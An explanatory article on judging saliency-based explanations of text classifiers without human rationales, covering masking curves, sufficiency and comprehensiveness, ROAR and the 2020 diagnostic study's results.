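# Judging explanations without human annotations: faithfulness, data consistency and confidence indication

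## Explanations, and why they are judged without human annotations

In natural language processing, an explanation of a prediction describes which parts of the input led the model to its output. For example, a text classifier takes a film review and returns a probability for each label, positive or negative. A neural classifier computes these probabilities with millions of arithmetic operations, too many for a person to follow, so researchers have built methods that trace the output back to particular words. Different methods often give different explanations for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to decide which to trust.

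One way to judge an explanation is to ask people which words justify the label and compare their answers with the explanation. The alternative, which needs no human annotations, is to test the explanation against the model itself by measuring diagnostic properties. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relied on for its prediction. Data consistency is the degree to which a model's explanations are similar for similar inputs. Confidence indication is how well the explanation alone predicts the model's confidence, meaning the probability the model gives to its predicted class.

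### Saliency scores and rationales

A classifier might label the invented review "The plot drags but Streep is superb" as positive. An explanation can consist of saliency scores, which are numbers showing how much each input word counted towards a given class. For the class "positive", they might be 0.6 for "superb", 0.3 for "Streep", −0.4 for "drags" and close to zero for the rest. The words have a different set of scores for "negative", where "drags" would probably score highest.

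The other common form is a rationale, a part of the input that serves as the explanation, here perhaps "Streep is superb". One can make a rationale by keeping the words with the highest saliency scores, or build a model that selects it as a step in making the prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, took the second approach, with a generator that selects fragments of the text and an encoder that makes the prediction from those fragments. They trained the system without example rationales, requiring only that the fragments be short, coherent and sufficient for the same prediction. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) sets much the same requirements and adds that no relevant evidence should remain outside the rationale. In long documents, a rationale often consists of whole sentences.

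### How the scores come about

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared six methods for computing saliency scores, three of which use gradients. The simplest of these three, called Saliency, takes the gradient of the class output with respect to the input. For each number that enters the network, this gradient measures how steeply the output for "positive" would change if that number changed a little. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced the method for images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), to highlight the areas of an image that distinguish a class.

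InputXGradient multiplies the gradient by the input, so even a steep gradient gives a small score when the input value is close to zero. The score is therefore closer to the input's contribution to the output than to the output's sensitivity to the input.

Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network by letting only non-negative gradients through each ReLU, a unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Springenberg and colleagues proposed the method in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) because it gave cleaner pictures than an earlier technique. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains that the method discards negative gradients because they lower the activation of the unit being visualised.

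In text models, each word enters the network as an embedding, a vector of numbers (300 of them in the 2020 study's convolutional network, 768 in its BERT model), so a gradient method gives each word a vector g rather than the single score the user wants. The vector is usually reduced to a score by taking either its mean, (g₁ + … + g_d)/d, where d is the number of entries, or its L2 norm, √(g₁² + … + g_d²). The choice can change how words rank. If "superb" has the vector (0.9, −0.8, 0.1, −0.2) and "is" has (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0), the mean gives "superb" 0 and "is" 0.05, so the less informative word ranks higher. The L2 norm gives them 1.22 and 0.14, which puts "superb" first, but it is never negative, so it cannot show that "drags" counted against the label.

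Atanasova and colleagues found a large difference between the L2 norm and the mean for two of the three gradient methods. They rescaled all their measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. For BERT on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, InputXGradient scored 0.796 with the L2 norm and 0.364 with the mean, and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.782 and 0.468. They conjecture that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. That probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since plain Saliency scored almost the same with both (0.781 and 0.772). The pattern would make sense if the Saliency gradients were averaged as absolute values, because positive and negative values then couldn't cancel out.

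The remaining three methods need no gradient. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a baseline value, normally zero, and records how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus did this with parts of an image in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

Shapley value sampling is based on a formula from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the change it makes to the output, averaged over all the ways of leaving the other words in or out. The seven words of the Streep review form 128 subsets, and each additional word doubles that number, so the sampling version uses a fixed number of random subsets. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, still lists this exponential growth among the method's limitations.

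*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier. LIME samples altered copies of the input, collects the model's prediction for each copy and fits a small linear model to the results. Words with large coefficients count as important. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that this procedure introduces its own uncertainty.

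Gradient methods are also much cheaper. For BERT on e-SNLI, Shapley value sampling took about 330 times the computation of a plain gradient.

### The case against relying on human rationales

The most direct way to choose between six methods is to compare their output with human rationales, the words or sentences that annotators marked as the reason for the correct label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets, is the largest effort to collect such rationales in one place. Marking all the evidence in a film review took a fluent English speaker five minutes. A Wikipedia passage with a yes/no question took 21 minutes. An article about a clinical trial took a medical professional 31 minutes and cost about 13 dollars, and the team had 125 of these articles annotated, once each. A developer with a classifier for some other kind of text would have to collect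 new rationales from scratch.

The cost of collecting human annotations is a practical obstacle, but its size depends on the task, and for short texts it is modest. DeYoung and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators who were already choosing a label needed little extra effort to mark their reasons as well. Atanasova and colleagues call word-level annotations "relatively easy to obtain" for text, at least compared with images, for which they found only one relevant dataset.

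Human rationales also vary with the instructions. The original annotators of the film reviews did not have to mark all the evidence, and in the validation reviews their marks cover 7.45 per cent of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive marks for 50 reviews, the share was 19.1 per cent. An explanation can therefore look wrong because it picks out genuine evidence that an annotator left unmarked. In e-SNLI, each pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and for pairs labelled "neutral" the rules allowed annotators to mark words only in the hypothesis. If a model relied on the premise for such a pair, an explanation that correctly showed this would disagree with the annotation.

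That last problem would remain even if annotation were free. In the Streep review example, the classifier might rely on her name because nearly all the training reviews that mention her were positive. A person asked to explain the classification would mark "superb", so an explanation that also marks "superb" would match the human annotation but be wrong about the model. An explanation that marks "Streep" would score badly, even though the developer needs to see it because the classifier would fail on a bad review of a Streep film.

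Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave this distinction its current form. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. A system trained on human-written explanations to generate text alongside each prediction will tend to produce plausible explanations, but there is no guarantee that they are faithful. They illustrate the harm with a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

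Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. The evaluation should not use the correct label either, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions also does not help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because highlighted content words would indicate a correct answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

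*Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021; published at AAAI 2022) objects to treating human rationales as a measure of plausibility alone. It is a follow-up to the 2020 study, by the same four researchers, on training models to explain themselves. It argues that in fact checking and question answering, the human rationale marks the information anyone would need to answer, so finding it is a precondition of a correct prediction. This is a good reason to train a model on human rationales. But agreement with them is not evidence of what a given model used, because a model can reach the correct verdict on a claim by a shortcut, and an explanation method can still highlight the right sentence.

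The terms have lasted. Palikhe and colleagues still assess explanation methods for language models by plausibility and faithfulness.

### From a list of properties to five measures

Faithfulness is one of several desirable properties of an explanation, and researchers had listed many such properties before anyone could measure most of them. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec published an influential list in 2018. *Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, presents their four properties of explanation methods, such as computational cost, and nine properties of individual explanations. The nine include fidelity (how well the explanation approximates the model's prediction), stability (whether similar inputs have similar explanations), consistency (whether models with similar predictions have similar explanations) and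 certainty (whether the explanation reflects how sure the model is). According to the chapter, it is unclear how to measure some of these properties.

ERASER turned part of this into formulas. It scores rationales on agreement with human rationales and on faithfulness. To score faithfulness, it removes words from the input and records how the predicted probability changes. ERASER presented these metrics as a starting point and left open how best to measure faithfulness.

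The 2020 diagnostic study then put five properties side by side, each with a number attached.

| Property in the 2020 study | What it asks | Nearest entry in the 2018 list | What it needs besides the model and its inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | Do the scores pick out the words that people marked? | Comprehensibility, loosely | Human rationales |
| Confidence indication | Can one predict the model's confidence from the scores? | Certainty | Nothing |
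| Faithfulness | Does performance fall when the top-scoring words go? | Fidelity | Correct labels |
| Rationale consistency | Do models that process an input alike have similar scores for it? | Consistency | Further trained models and correct labels |
| Dataset consistency | Do inputs that one model processes alike have similar scores? | Stability | Correct labels |

The follow-up paper renamed dataset consistency "data consistency". For both kinds of consistency, Atanasova and colleagues departed from the 2018 list by comparing the network's internal activations, arguing that two similar predictions can come from quite different reasoning. The last column also shows that "without human annotations" here means without human rationales. Three of the four remaining measures, as the study computed them, still use the correct label of each text. For faithfulness, this goes against the advice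 of Jacovi and Goldberg.

The 2022 training paper kept three of the five: faithfulness, data consistency and confidence indication. It dropped rationale consistency because that requires training a second model, which takes a lot of computation. It left out human agreement because its main model already learns from human rationales, which would make a training signal for agreement redundant. A developer who has no human rationales cannot compute human agreement at all.

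### The design of the 2020 study

Much of the evidence on these properties comes from this one study. It used three datasets, all with word-level human annotations, because agreement with human annotations was one of the properties it tested.

| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Test texts | Average length in tokens | Tokens marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 549,367 | 9,824 | 27.4 | 5.3 |
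| Movie Reviews ("IMDB" in the study's tables) | Sentiment of a long review | 1,399 | 199 | 834.9 | 56.2 |
| Tweet Sentiment Extraction | Sentiment of a tweet | 21,983 | 2,748 | 20.5 | 10.0 |

A token is a word or a piece of one. The film reviews are the odd ones out, roughly thirty times as long as the other texts and with a very small test set. (The study's text lists a neutral class for them, while ERASER has only positive and negative.)

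Atanasova and colleagues trained three kinds of network on each dataset. The convolutional network (CNN) looks at short windows of neighbouring words. The LSTM reads the text in order and keeps a memory of what came before. BERT-base is a Transformer with 110 million parameters, pre-trained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned. BERT did best on all three datasets, with F1 scores (1 is perfect) of 0.892 on e-SNLI, 0.856 on the film reviews and 0.781 on the tweets. The LSTM reached only 0.567 on the film reviews, which the researchers attribute to the reviews' length. That model had barely learned the task, so the results for its explanations deserve less weight.

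The researchers trained each network five times from different random seeds, because the same architecture ends up with different weights each time, and reported averages with their spread. They also kept five untrained copies of each network with random weights. The six methods make nine variants when the two ways of collapsing a gradient vector are counted separately, and the researchers ran all nine on every combination of network and dataset.

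They were compared with a baseline that gives each word a random saliency score, because their figures would be hard to interpret without one. For example, people marked about half of each tweet, so random scores reach an average precision of 0.573 against the human marks on the tweets, but only 0.079 on the film reviews.

These 2020-era models each pick a label from a short fixed list, and the researchers could run all the experiments on a single graphics card. Large language models have since taken over much of this work, and they mostly generate free text, so the study's rankings of methods are mainly evidence about small classifiers.

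## Measuring faithfulness by removing words

If an explanation names the words a model relied on, removing those words should change the prediction more than removing others. Removal tests check this by masking or deleting part of the input, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. They require no human rationales or knowledge of the model's internals, only the ability to run the model many times. Researchers dispute how far to trust the results, because text with words removed looks unlike anything in the training data.

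### The masking curve

Atanasova and colleagues apply the test to a whole dataset at once. They rank the tokens in each test text by saliency score, replace the top 10 per cent with a mask token, a placeholder with no meaning, and have the model classify all the masked texts. They repeat this with the top 20 per cent, the top 30 per cent and so on until every token is masked. At each step they measure the model's performance as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. Together with the score on the intact texts, this gives eleven points, F₀, F₁₀, …, F₁₀₀, that form a curve of performance against the share of tokens masked.

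The area under the curve turns these points into a single number. If straight lines join the points, the area is

10 × (F₀/2 + F₁₀ + F₂₀ + … + F₉₀ + F₁₀₀/2).

F1 lies between 0 and 1, so the area lies between 0 and 100, and one can read it as the model's average F1, in per cent, over the course of the masking. Every ranking starts from the same intact texts and ends with the same fully masked ones, so rankings can differ only in how F1 changes in between. If a ranking puts the important words first, F1 falls early and the area is small.

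The formula in the paper doesn't match the caption of its results table. The formula plots F₀ − Fᵢ, the performance lost at each step, so a good ranking of words would have a large area. According to the caption, lower scores are better, which is only true if the curve shows the performance that remains. The two areas contain the same information, because they add up to 100 × F₀, but anyone who mistakes one for the other will reverse the ranking of methods. Atanasova and colleagues left both the formula and caption unchanged in the published conference version.

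The areas below follow the table, where lower is better, because the numbers only make sense on that reading. BERT starts from an F1 of 0.892 on e-SNLI. The area is 56.05 for random saliency scores and 37.05 for InputXGradient with the L2 norm. If these areas measure remaining performance, BERT's F1 averaged about 0.56 when words were removed at random and 0.37 when the words that InputXGradient ranked highest were removed. If they measured lost performance, removing the words that InputXGradient ranked highest would have lowered BERT's F1 less than removing random words, which would contradict the study's conclusion that gradient methods are the most faithful.

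### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "Truly superb film, see it" a probability of 0.95 of being positive. Explanation A ranks the words superb, truly, film, see, it, and Explanation B ranks them in reverse. The table shows the probability of "positive" as the words are removed one by one.

| Words masked | Next word in A's order | Probability | Next word in B's order | Probability |
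|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.95 | – | 0.95 |
| 1 | superb | 0.60 | it | 0.94 |
| 2 | truly | 0.55 | see | 0.92 |
| 3 | film | 0.52 | film | 0.90 |
| 4 | see | 0.50 | truly | 0.85 |
| 5 | it | 0.50 | superb | 0.50 |

Each step masks a fifth of the text, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the area for A is 0.2 × (0.475 + 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.52 + 0.50 + 0.25) = 0.579. The same calculation for B gives 0.867. Explanation A has the lower area, so it is more faithful by this measure.

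Some researchers run both removal orders for every explanation and use the difference. One measure in *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that process documents as text and images, subtracts the most-relevant-first curve from the least-relevant-first curve and averages the gap over all steps. In the example, the average gap is 0.24 for A and −0.24 for B. The subtraction helps with a fragile model whose output collapses as soon as anything is missing. Such a model would have a low curve under any ranking, but the gap between its two curves would be close to zero.

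The example tracks the probability for one text, whereas the 2020 curve tracks F1 over a dataset, and F1 changes only when a predicted label changes. If the classifier predicts "positive" at any probability above 0.50, masking "superb" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60 but leaves the label, and therefore F1, unchanged. This matters less over thousands of texts, because some of them cross the threshold at each step, but with 199 film reviews the curve is much coarser. F1 also depends on the correct labels, so masking can raise it where the model was initially wrong.

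Both versions of the curve use only the order of the saliency scores. An explanation that gives "superb" 0.9 and "truly" 0.01 gets the same area as one that gives them 0.31 and 0.30. Other measures test the sizes as well. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe one called infidelity. It changes the input x by a random amount I, uses the saliency scores φ to predict how much the model's score s should change, and averages the squared error of that prediction:

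infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

A low value means that the saliency scores predict the model's response well in quantity, not just in rank.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues test rationales rather than rankings, and they score each text separately by its probability. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that model m gives to class j for the input x, where j is the class the model predicts for the full text. Let r be the rationale and x∖r the text without it. Then

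comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ.

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's prediction falls when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. A negative value means the model became more confident without the rationale. Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better, even though the name suggests the opposite.

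The five-word example already contains the probabilities needed to score one-word rationales. Explanation A's top word is "superb". Without it the probability is 0.60, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. With "superb" alone the probability is 0.85, as B's column shows after four words are removed, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. Explanation B does worse on both measures. Its top word is "it", which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45.

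Papers differ in which measure they call sufficiency and which they call comprehensiveness. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), a study of explanation methods' biases toward certain words and positions, describes sufficiency as the change from removing the rationale and comprehensiveness as the change from removing the other words. This is the reverse of the definitions above, so comparing figures across papers requires knowing which words each paper removed.

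#### From a ranking to a rationale

The formulas require a rationale, but a saliency method only ranks the tokens. DeYoung and colleagues use the top k tokens as the rationale, where k is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. This method still depends on human annotation, but only for one number per dataset.

The choice of k affects the scores a lot. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) points out that comprehensiveness naturally rises as the fraction of removed words grows, and sufficiency naturally falls as the fraction of kept words grows. If explanation A uses the two-word rationale "truly superb", its comprehensiveness rises from 0.35 to 0.40 and its sufficiency falls from 0.10 to 0.05, although the ranking is the same.

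To avoid depending on a single cutoff, DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over rationales made from the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. The result, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), doesn't require human rationales. Later papers vary the percentages. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how pruning attention layers affects a language model's explanations, uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. In short texts, several cutoffs select the same tokens. An e-SNLI pair averages 16 tokens by ERASER's count, so the top 1 and 5 per cent both round up to one token.

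These averages stop once half the text is removed, whereas the 2020 masking curve continues until every word is masked. Much of the area under that curve therefore comes from texts that are mostly placeholders.

#### When the two measures disagree

A rationale can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a classifier gives "Superb and never dull" a probability of 0.95 of being positive. It gives "superb" alone 0.94 and the remaining text, "and never dull", 0.85. As a rationale, "superb" therefore has an excellent sufficiency of 0.01 but a weak comprehensiveness of 0.10. Removing "never" instead leaves "Superb and dull", and the probability drops to 0.60. But "never" alone carries almost no information about the sentiment, and gets 0.45. As a rationale, "never" therefore has a better comprehensiveness than "superb", at 0.35, but a worse sufficiency, at 0.50.

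Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. They attribute this to an ambiguity in rationales. Highlighting a word can mean that the prediction depends on it, or that the word is enough to support the prediction. In their view, no single measure is correct in general, and the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to know whether deleting a name would change a decision needs comprehensiveness. Sufficiency suits a reader who will see only the rationale and wants to know whether the model could have decided from that alone.

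### How the methods compare with random saliency

The following table gives the areas Atanasova and colleagues report for BERT (lower is better), averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random saliency | 56.05 (0.71) | 49.26 (1.94) | 56.45 (2.37) |
| InputXGradient, L2 norm | 37.05 (2.29) | 50.22 (8.85) | 37.04 (2.69) |
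| Saliency, L2 norm | 38.01 (2.19) | 49.05 (9.16) | 39.29 (3.14) |
| Guided Backpropagation, L2 norm | 38.01 (2.19) | 49.47 (8.89) | 39.26 (3.18) |
| Saliency, mean | 37.98 (2.18) | 49.32 (9.01) | 39.20 (3.06) |
| LIME | 48.14 (10.8) | 59.04 (13.7) | 42.17 (7.89) |
| Guided Backpropagation, mean | 53.43 (1.00) | 67.68 (6.94) | 57.56 (2.60) |
| Occlusion | 55.24 (3.77) | 69.00 (6.22) | 52.23 (4.29) |
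| Shapley value sampling | 56.05 (0.71) | 65.84 (11.8) | 52.99 (4.24) |
| InputXGradient, mean | 56.98 (1.89) | 64.47 (8.70) | 55.52 (2.59) |

On e-SNLI, the best gradient variants score 18 or 19 points below random, a gap many times their standard deviation. The results on the tweets are nearly the same. LIME beats random on average on both datasets, but its standard deviation on e-SNLI is 10.8, so its quality depended heavily on which of the five trained copies of BERT it was explaining. Occlusion scores almost the same as random on e-SNLI.

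On the film reviews, no method clearly beats random. The lowest area, 49.05 for Saliency with the L2 norm, is only 0.21 below random, with a standard deviation of 9.16. This is probably because a long review repeats its verdict in many places, so BERT can still classify it without the highest-ranked words. Occlusion's area is 69.00, almost 20 points worse than random. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since masking one word out of several hundred hardly changes the output and so makes the ranking mostly noise. But noise alone should give an area close to random. Occlusion systematically ranked the important words low, and the paper does not explain why.

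The figure for Shapley value sampling on e-SNLI is probably a mistake. Its mean and standard deviation both match the random baseline's to two decimals, which would hardly ever happen in two separate experiments. Atanasova and colleagues print the same figures in the published version, so the correct value remains unknown.

Another weakness is that the results table has a single random baseline for all three networks, although they start from different F1 scores. The LSTM scores only 0.567 on film reviews before any words are removed, so its curve is low however the words are ranked. All nine of its areas on this dataset, from 35.87 to 46.00, are below the random baseline's 49.26, but this is not evidence that its explanations are good.

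#### Gradients or missing signs?

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are the most faithful. Their table supports a narrower claim, because two gradient variants, InputXGradient and Guided Backpropagation with the mean, do about as badly as Occlusion. The successful variants seem to share another trait, unsigned scores. The L2 norm ranks a word that counts strongly against the label near the top, alongside the words that count for it.

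Saliency with the mean is an exception only if the researchers kept the signs when they averaged, and the BERT scores are evidence that they didn't. Guided Backpropagation differs from plain Saliency only at ReLU units, and BERT uses the smoother GELU instead. The two methods should therefore compute the same gradients in BERT. With the L2 norm, both score 38.01 on e-SNLI. With the mean, Saliency scores 37.98 and Guided Backpropagation 53.43, so the difference must arise after the gradients are computed. Taking absolute values of Saliency's gradients before averaging would produce it. If Saliency with the mean is counted as unsigned, the four unsigned variants beat all five signed ones on all nine combinations of network and dataset.

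This result is strange because signs should help in a masking test. When only the supporting words are removed, the opposing words remain and can change the predicted label. The clearest example is LIME with the convolutional network on tweets. Its area is 65.78, while the network's F1 without masking is 0.730, so performance must have stayed near its starting level through most of the masking. Yet the words that LIME ranked highest matched the human annotations much better than random ones did (0.737 against 0.573). One possible cause is that the test ranked words by their scores for the wrong class, which would hurt signed scores far more than unsigned ones. This is a guess, because the paper specifies the class used for human agreement but not the one used for faithfulness. Either way, the table is weak evidence that gradients as such are more faithful than methods that perturb the input.

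### Does the ranking of methods hold elsewhere?

An earlier experiment by DeYoung and colleagues suggests the opposite. They compared LIME, simple gradients and attention weights (the weights a network uses to combine its tokens) on a classifier that feeds BERT's output into an LSTM. The figures are averages over the five cuts.

| Scores from | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency |
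|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME has the best score in every column, and on e-SNLI its comprehensiveness is more than twice that of the gradient. On film reviews, all three methods beat random on both measures, so long texts don't necessarily cause the failure seen for every method there in the 2020 study. The classifier was also much better at the task, with an F1 of 0.970 compared with 0.856 for BERT.

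Several differences between the experiments could have reversed the order of LIME and the gradient. LIME learns from the model's probabilities on altered copies of the text. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also measure such probabilities, so they suit LIME better than F1 does. The number of altered copies may also matter. In the computation figures that Atanasova and colleagues report, LIME with BERT on e-SNLI used less computation than Occlusion, which needs only about one run of the model per word. On the tweets, LIME used over a hundred times as much and was only about five points behind the best gradient method. LIME may therefore have had too few altered copies on e-SNLI, though it also did badly with the convolutional network on film reviews, where it had plenty of computation.

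Removal tests from 2025 and 2026 have not settled the matter, since they mostly compare other sets of methods. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tests language models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. These models return probabilities over a fixed list of options instead of text, which makes them much closer to the classifiers of 2020 than to a chatbot. On e-SNLI and other datasets, the study examines LIME, leave-one-out (Occlusion that deletes the word) and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a weighted regression over up to 512 subsets of the words. It includes no gradient methods, which need access to a model's weights, so it cannot show whether they would still come first. It is also a preprint by a single researcher.

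Delaunay also explains why removing one word at a time (leave-one-out) works badly on a confident model. A medical note might contain two warning signs, either of which is enough for the model to classify the case as urgent. Deleting one might reduce the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, which is a large loss of evidence. But the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943, so leave-one-out gives that sign a score of 0.046. The other sign gets a similarly small score for the same reason, so both look unimportant. LIME and KernelSHAP also try inputs with both signs missing, so they are more likely to detect that the signs matter.

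The same flattening affects comprehensiveness, which is a difference between probabilities, so Delaunay computes it in log-odds too. Running KernelSHAP on log-odds instead of probabilities improved its faithfulness on this version of the measure (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests). Some advantage is unsurprising, because the method and the measure then use the same scale.

*Contrast-CAT* (2025) introduces a method that uses a classifier's internal activations and tests it on transformer text classifiers. The test masks 10 to 90 per cent of the words in steps of ten, once starting with the most relevant words and once with the least relevant. When the most relevant words were masked first, the new method scored on average 1.30 times as high as the next best method on the drop in probability and 2.25 times as high on a log-odds measure. When the least relevant were masked first,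 the factors were 1.34 and 1.03. The method's designers produced these results, so they need independent repetition before the method can displace older ones.

Researchers who need a faithful method tend to follow the ERASER result. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses LIME and KernelSHAP, citing DeYoung and colleagues for the claim that methods of this type usually do well on faithfulness. Because the scores take a lot of computation, it computes them for only 200 texts per dataset. The two main comparisons conflict, so a developer choosing a method for a new classifier would do better to run a removal test on that classifier, with a random ranking as the baseline, than to adopt the winner from either comparison.

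## What removal tests can and cannot show

A removal test treats a change in the model's output as evidence that the removed words mattered, but the output can also change because the altered input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from anything in the training data. A classifier trained on whole reviews has never seen one in which a third of the words are placeholders, and nothing in its training determined how it should respond to such a review.

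### How much of the drop comes from damaged inputs?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this problem for images. Their ResNet-50 classifier was 76.68 per cent accurate on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new models from scratch on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the images, and the first model failed mainly because the input was unfamiliar.

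Comparing a ranking with a random one deals with part of the problem, because removing the same number of words damages the text about as much. But deleting a verb usually leaves stranger text than deleting an adverb, so a ranking that puts verbs first could beat random for that reason alone. Masking words instead of deleting them doesn't seem to help much. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports similar sufficiency scores for both methods, which leaves open whether both are distorted.

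### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes saliency scores for every training and test input, replaces the top-scoring share of each input, trains a new model on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. If the scores picked out the important parts, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random removal. The only methods that clearly did better were two that combine the explanations of 15 noisy copies of each image.

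ROAR takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five training runs each, or 1,350 in total. For the nine variants and ten masking steps of the 2020 diagnostic study, ROAR would take 450 training runs for each pair of network and dataset, compared with five for the original test.

A bigger concern is that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose a classifier relies on the name "Streep" and an explanation correctly ranks the name first. A new classifier trained on the reviews without the name can learn to use "superb" and similar words and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a correct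 explanation a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020), which presents a method for explaining image classifiers, likewise describes ROAR as more an indicator of a dataset's key features than of a particular model's.

Hooker and colleagues defended retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carry a signal about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that carry no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made a useless ranking look good, whereas with retraining it held until they began removing the four informative features.

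However, the formula that generated the data allows another reading. All 16 features share a noise term roughly ten times as large as the signal. A linear model can use the twelve features without signal to estimate this noise and subtract it, so the original model does give them weight. On this reading, the early fall in accuracy correctly showed that the model used these twelve features, and ROAR correctly showed that the other four features in the data are enough.

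ROAR scores can also improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the saliency scores of images before using them to decide which pixels to remove. The blurring used no information from the image or the model, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase what it reveals about its source, it could not add information about what the model relied on. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions.

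Song and colleagues trace the effect to the shape of the removed area. Removal based on blurred scores tends to take out solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than taking out scattered pixels. In their test on the CUB-200 image dataset, retrained models had an accuracy of 0.71 after random removal of half the pixels, but only 0.28 after removal of a random rectangle of the same size. Neither method used the model to choose which pixels to remove. Rankings that lead to the removal of whole phrases might have a similar advantage in text, though Song and colleagues tested only images.

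### Training the model on masked inputs

Another option is to train the model on masked inputs before trying to explain it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. They replaced a varying share of the tokens, from none to all, with a mask, and the model learned to reconstruct the originals. The mask so came to stand for "no information at this position".

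Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions, both relative to a stated set of interventions such as masking a token. The first, agreement, requires the saliency scores to predict what each intervention does. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ the change that the scores predict, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training covered the kind of altered input that the intervention produces.

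An explanation can fail either condition. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradients fail agreement, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and masking a word is a large change. Occlusion with an arbitrary baseline fails validity, because the model was never trained to handle that baseline. Ordinary removal tests have the same weakness, since they check something like agreement on inputs that may not be valid.

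This approach needs no second model, so the model tested is the one being explained. But it requires control over training, so it can't be applied to a classifier already in use unless the developer fine-tunes it on masked text. Madsen and colleagues attribute the fine-tuning method to earlier work and expect it to give weaker guarantees. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the explanations then describe the fine-tuned model. Even a model trained on masked text may have seen few texts like those in a removal test, because training masks words at random and the test masks the most informative ones first.

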